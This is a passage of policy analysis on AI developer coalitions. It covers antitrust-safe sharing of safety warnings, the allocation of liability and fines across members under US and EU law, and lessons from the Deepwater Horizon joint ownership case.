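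A company usually takes less antitrust risk by reporting a concern to the government than by sharing it with a competitor. American courts generally protect genuine requests for government action from antitrust liability, even if the action would hurt a rival. Amazon therefore took less risk by bringing its June warning about Anthropic's model to officials than it would have by agreeing with other developers to boycott the model.

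### Safeguards that serve both aims

The testing agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in the autumn is a good model for sharing only what safety requires. According to Fladgate, each would test the other's commercially available models and promise not to keep the other's data. Neither would need to disclose an unreleased product. A coalition could adopt similar limits, along with these rules:

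- Members send safety warnings to the overseer at the same time as to one another. The overseer then has a record if somebody later claims that the exchange was a cover for collusion.
- A warning explains the fault, how to reproduce it and how to block it. It leaves out prices, customers, costs and release dates.
- Staff who receive a rival's confidential information don't set prices or plan competing products.
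- A competition lawyer attends meetings between rivals, and the overseer can read the minutes.
- Exclusive access ends on a fixed date unless the coalition gives the overseer a reason to extend it.
- Before a major change to its rules, the coalition asks for a business review letter or EU guidance and publishes its request.
- Each member decides for itself whether to withdraw or delay its own products, and records why.

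Under the last rule, if a fault affects competing models, eleven developers might withdraw theirs while the twelfth keeps selling. The eleven can't safely make a pact to prevent this, but they can give their evidence to a regulator with the power to order all twelve to stop selling.

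## Dividing liability and penalties after harm

If a jointly run system harms somebody, a court has to decide which members pay. Under several liability, each responsible party pays only its own share of the damages, so the victim can be left short if one of them has no money. Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then recover the others' shares through a contribution claim.

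Suppose a system causes $100 million of harm. A court assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to the developer, 30 per cent to the member that operated the system and 20 per cent to a joint venture set up for the project. The venture holds $5 million and has no insurance, while the other two can pay whatever they owe.

Under several liability, the victim recovers $50 million from the developer, $30 million from the operating member and $5 million from the venture, or $85 million in all. Under joint and several liability, the victim recovers the full $100 million, and the two solvent parties cover the $15 million that the venture can't pay. Some laws split this shortfall in proportion to responsibility, while others leave it with whoever paid the victim. Under the second rule, if the victim sued only the operating member, that member would get back $50 million from the developer and $5 million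 from the venture, and bear $45 million itself.

Members often add an indemnity, a promise by one to cover another's costs. If the operating member has promised to cover anything the developer has to pay, the victim can still collect $100 million from the developer, which then bills the operating member.

| Final cost ($ million) | Several liability | Joint and several, shortfall split in proportion | Joint and several, with the indemnity |
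|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50 | 59.4 | 0 |
| Operating member | 30 | 35.6 | 95 |
| Joint venture | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Victim receives | 85 | 100 | 100 |

The indemnity can't reduce the victim's claim, because the victim never signed it. Under several liability, though, it can reduce what the victim collects. Say the operating member owed $30 million to the victim and $50 million to the developer under the indemnity, but had only $60 million. In a bankruptcy that paid both at the same rate, the victim would get $22.5 million from the member instead of $30 million.

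Several liability also gives members a reason to move risky work into a company with little money. If the venture had done more of the work and the court had assigned it 60 per cent of the liability, the developer 30 per cent and the operating member 10 per cent, the victim would recover only $45 million.

Joint and several liability seems the better default for a coalition, because somebody has to bear an insolvent member's share, and the other members chose to work with that partner, which the victim usually didn't. The usual objection is that a company with 5 per cent of the responsibility may end up paying for nearly everything, which could keep careful, well-funded organisations out of coalitions. Perhaps an insurance fund could protect the smallest members.

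### The American position

Each American state has its own rule. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant more than 50 per cent responsible. The developer in the example would therefore owe $50 million there, but it would owe the full $100 million if it were 51 per cent responsible. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but not for pain and suffering. If $40 million of the harm were pain and suffering, the victim could collect up to $97 million there.

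The victim must also establish that someone is liable, normally by proving carelessness or a defective product. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a panel at the research institute RAND whose members thought that data-breach lawsuits could shift from the company that lost the data to the developer whose AI the hackers misused. The panel also warned that state courts may rule very differently. A coalition operating nationwide therefore can't assume that one state's rule will apply to every victim.

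### Compensation in the EU

Under Article 82 of the EU's GDPR, someone harmed by the handling of their personal data can claim full compensation from any controller responsible for any part of the damage. The controller that pays can then recover the others' shares. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible". A processor, such as a cloud host that handles data for a controller, is liable only if it broke its own duties under the regulation or departed from the controller's lawful instructions.

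In a European version of the Cancer AI Alliance, a patient whose records leaked from one hospital could claim full compensation from the coordinating centre if the centre was a joint controller and its rules had contributed to the leak. The centre would then have to seek the hospital's share from the hospital.

Physical harm and lost data come under product liability, where the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them, and no contract can limit that claim.

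A member that only uses the system is normally not liable under the directive. A member can be liable if it substantially modifies the system outside the developer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A third party's carelessness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so if a defect in the developer's system helped cause the $100 million of harm, the developer could owe the full amount even though the operating member's mistakes contributed 30 per cent. National law would determine whether the developer could recover that 30 per cent from that member.

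Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The water company whose equipment an AI agent wrecked in the invented incident would therefore get nothing under it and would have to rely on a contract or an ordinary negligence claim. The proposed AI Liability Directive would not help, because the European Commission withdrew it in late 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

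The directive gives victims more access to evidence, but this may help them less against a coalition. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" once the victim has a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the defendant proves otherwise. But if another member holds the useful logs, the defendant can truthfully say that it doesn't have them. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

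The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. If a coalition launches a system before the new rules take effect but substantially changes it in an update after that date, the result counts as a new product and the new rules apply. An overseer should therefore ask for a dated list of versions.

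Many countries will miss the deadline for writing the directive into national law. By early November only Hungary and Croatia had finished, and 13 of the 27 member states had reported no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft by December 4, although officials said they would meet the deadline. Until a country writes the directive into its law, victims generally can't enforce it against a private company. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software in October, but it doesn't expect to issue its final report until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

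### Fines when the offender has little turnover

Many EU laws limit fines to a percentage of the offender's turnover, so it matters whether an authority can also count the owners' turnover. If a joint venture has a turnover of €50 million and the owner that controls it has €4 billion, counting the owner's turnover would raise that limit about 80-fold.

| Law | Highest possible fine | Venture's turnover only | With the owner's turnover |
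|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | 10% of turnover | €5 million | €405 million |
| GDPR, most serious breaches | 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | €20 million | €162 million |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €15 million | €121.5 million |

Competition law has the clearest rule on when the owners of a joint venture are liable for its conduct. In 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine on the chemical company Dow because a joint venture it owned equally with DuPont had taken part in a synthetic rubber cartel. The European Commission had made the two parents jointly and severally liable for €44.25 million and fined Dow a further €4.4 million. Dow argued that a half-owner can only block decisions, not direct the business. The court agreed that the ability to influence a venture isn't enough for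 liability, but found the Commission had shown that both parents actually exercised decisive influence, including over the venture's strategic decisions. The Commission didn't have to prove that Dow knew about the cartel.

Holding a joint venture's owners liable raises the maximum fine, as Wolters Kluwer's *50:50 joint ventures* points out, and gives the authority someone with money to collect from. A small owner may still avoid a fine. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, describes a venture in which the owners with 50 and 30 per cent were liable and the owner with 20 per cent was not fined. The court considered whether the owners had to agree on important decisions, whether they shared managers with the venture and whether they did business with it. A developer that supplies a model to its own joint venture already has the last of these links.

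Data protection law has moved in the same direction. Pingen (2025), in *ECJ*, reports a ruling that a GDPR fine may take account of the turnover of a whole corporate group. The case concerned ILVA, a Danish furniture chain that had kept former customers' data. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, prosecutors sought 1.5 million kroner based on the group's turnover, but a lower court imposed 100,000 based on ILVA's own. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* explains that the group's turnover sets the maximum fine, and the actual fine must also reflect what the offender can afford.

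A higher maximum fine doesn't by itself make the owners pay. If a regulator fines a venture €100 million and the venture has only €5 million, the regulator needs a separate legal basis to collect the rest from the owners. ILVA also belonged to one group, so the ruling doesn't settle how to treat a venture with several independent owners. The law is even less certain under the AI Act, since the Commission's power to fine model providers is only a few months old.

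American penalties more often depend on the violation than on turnover. California's frontier AI law caps penalties for large developers at $1 million per violation. The federal Clean Water Act sets oil spill penalties by the day or by the barrel. It can impose them on every owner of a well, which produced an unusually good test of shared liability.

### The Deepwater Horizon well

On April 20, 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and spilling about 3.19 million barrels of oil into the sea. BP owned 65 per cent of the well and operated it, while Anadarko owned 25 per cent and MOEX 10 per cent. Their operating agreement gave BP the exclusive right and duty to run the work and barred the other two from controlling or directing it.

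The victims and the authorities didn't have to follow that division. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015) records that the Coast Guard jointly billed BP, Anadarko, MOEX and Transocean, the rig's owner, for the response, and that each was liable for the full amount. BP paid promptly, then asked its partners for their shares.

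Anadarko refused to share the costs for about 18 months, arguing that BP had been grossly negligent, which would have released Anadarko from paying under the agreement. In October 2011, Anadarko settled by paying BP $4 billion, and BP agreed to cover any future compensation claims against Anadarko, but not penalties or punitive damages. MOEX had settled with BP the same year for more than $1 billion, according to gCaptain's *Anadarko Ordered to Pay $159.5 Million for Deepwater Horizon Spill*.

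Because BP paid early, the Coast Guard didn't have to wait for the partners to resolve their dispute. This is the main advantage of joint and several liability, though it worked so smoothly here partly because BP could afford to pay first.

The government then sought penalties from the passive owners too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *BP Has Settled Its Clean Water Act Penalty Claims* (2015) notes that this was almost unprecedented. MOEX settled, but Anadarko went to trial. The court had already ruled that Anadarko wasn't negligent, and that any access it had to information about the well didn't oblige it to step in. But the penalty applied to owners regardless of fault. The maximum was $1,100 a barrel, or about $3.5 billion, and the government wanted well over $1 billion. The judge set the penalty at $50 a barrel, or $159.5 million, 4.5 per cent of the maximum.

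| Owner | Share of the well | Settlement paid to BP | Civil water pollution penalty | Penalty per percentage point owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP (operator) | 65% | | $5.5 billion | $85 million |
| Anadarko | 25% | $4 billion | $159.5 million | $6.4 million |
| MOEX | 10% | More than $1 billion | $90 million, including environmental projects | $9 million |

The partners' payments to BP roughly matched their ownership shares, but the penalties depended much more on fault. The judge still thought Anadarko should pay something, because it had been part of the "polluting enterprise" and the public shouldn't bear the enterprise's costs. Offshore Engineer's *Anadarko hit with US$159.5 million Macondo fine* reports Anadarko's reply that punishing a non-operator for events beyond its control was inconsistent with the law's purpose.

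### Whether liability made the partners watch

There is little sign that liability made Anadarko supervise BP before the blowout. Its exposure to a large share of any cleanup bill should have been reason enough to do so, since the cost-cutting decisions that the court examined had saved it only about $3.4 million. But Anadarko had no contractual right to direct BP. It also had little reason to expect a penalty, because the government had rarely pursued passive owners, so the spill is weak evidence on whether penalties deter.

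The judge doubted that the penalty would make partners much more involved in operations. He thought a heavy penalty might discourage investment, but might also make investors choose their operators more carefully. Nobody could test these predictions at the trial. Choosing a careful operator is useful, but it does nothing about an operator that becomes careless after the work begins.

Whether inspection is worth its cost also depends on what a partner can do with the findings. Suppose a passive owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $4 billion, an expected loss of $4 million. An inspection programme that costs $1 million and halves the risk is worth paying for, because it cuts the expected loss by $2 million. But if the owner can't make the operator act on the findings, the programme saves nothing. If the operator has promised to cover all the owner's losses and can pay, the owner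 again has no financial reason to inspect.

A partner that intervenes also risks becoming responsible for the result. If Anadarko had taken over a decision at the well and been grossly negligent, its maximum penalty would have risen to $4,300 a barrel. An AI company's lawyers might advise it to leave a partner's system alone for the same reason. A coalition agreement should give passive owners the right to inspect the system and demand a pause. An overseer should treat reasonable use of that right as evidence of care, not as proof that the owner was running the system.

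### What to require in advance

An overseer that can set conditions should first require money to cover claims. In the $100 million example, the joint venture could pay its own share with $15 million of insurance, but it would need $95 million of insurance if a victim could sue it for the full loss. Some business policies now exclude losses from generative AI, so the overseer has to check the exclusions as well as the amount of cover. The policy should require the insurer to warn the overseer before cancelling it. Insurers can also help with supervision by making proper documentation, testing and monitoring a condition of cover, as participants in the panel that Saunders-Medina describes noted.

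Insurance may run out, and many legal systems don't let it pay fines. A parent guarantee, in which the owners promise to pay what their venture can't, covers much of the shortfall. Each owner should guarantee the whole amount, since if two owners promise only $7.5 million each and one fails, half the money is lost. An owner that sells its stake should stay bound by the guarantee for the time it was in the venture. The Commission fined Dow, for example, more than two years after Dow had left the rubber venture.

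Coalition members need to keep records for as long as victims can bring claims. Under the EU directive, a victim normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, with a limit of ten years from the product's launch, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Keeping every user session for that long would be expensive and harm privacy. A reasonable compromise is to keep version histories, test results and major decisions for the full period, delete ordinary sessions sooner, and preserve everything relevant as soon as a member suspects harm. Matheson advises companies to settle who can change each safety-critical part of a product, who reviews its performance and who decides on a remedy. In a coalition, any member that a victim can sue should also have a contractual right to the other members' logs.

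The coalition must also name a party that victims can sue, and that party must have enough money to pay claims and an address in each region where the coalition operates. The EU directive already lets victims of an American developer's product sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in Europe, but a representative may be a small office with few assets. A consortium without a company of its own should name one member to accept claims for the whole group, and the other members should promise in writing to reimburse that member.

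An overseer can test these arrangements by sending the coalition a claim from an imaginary victim. Within about a week, the coalition should be able to say who will answer the claim, which insurer will pay, how much the owners have guaranteed and who will produce the logs.
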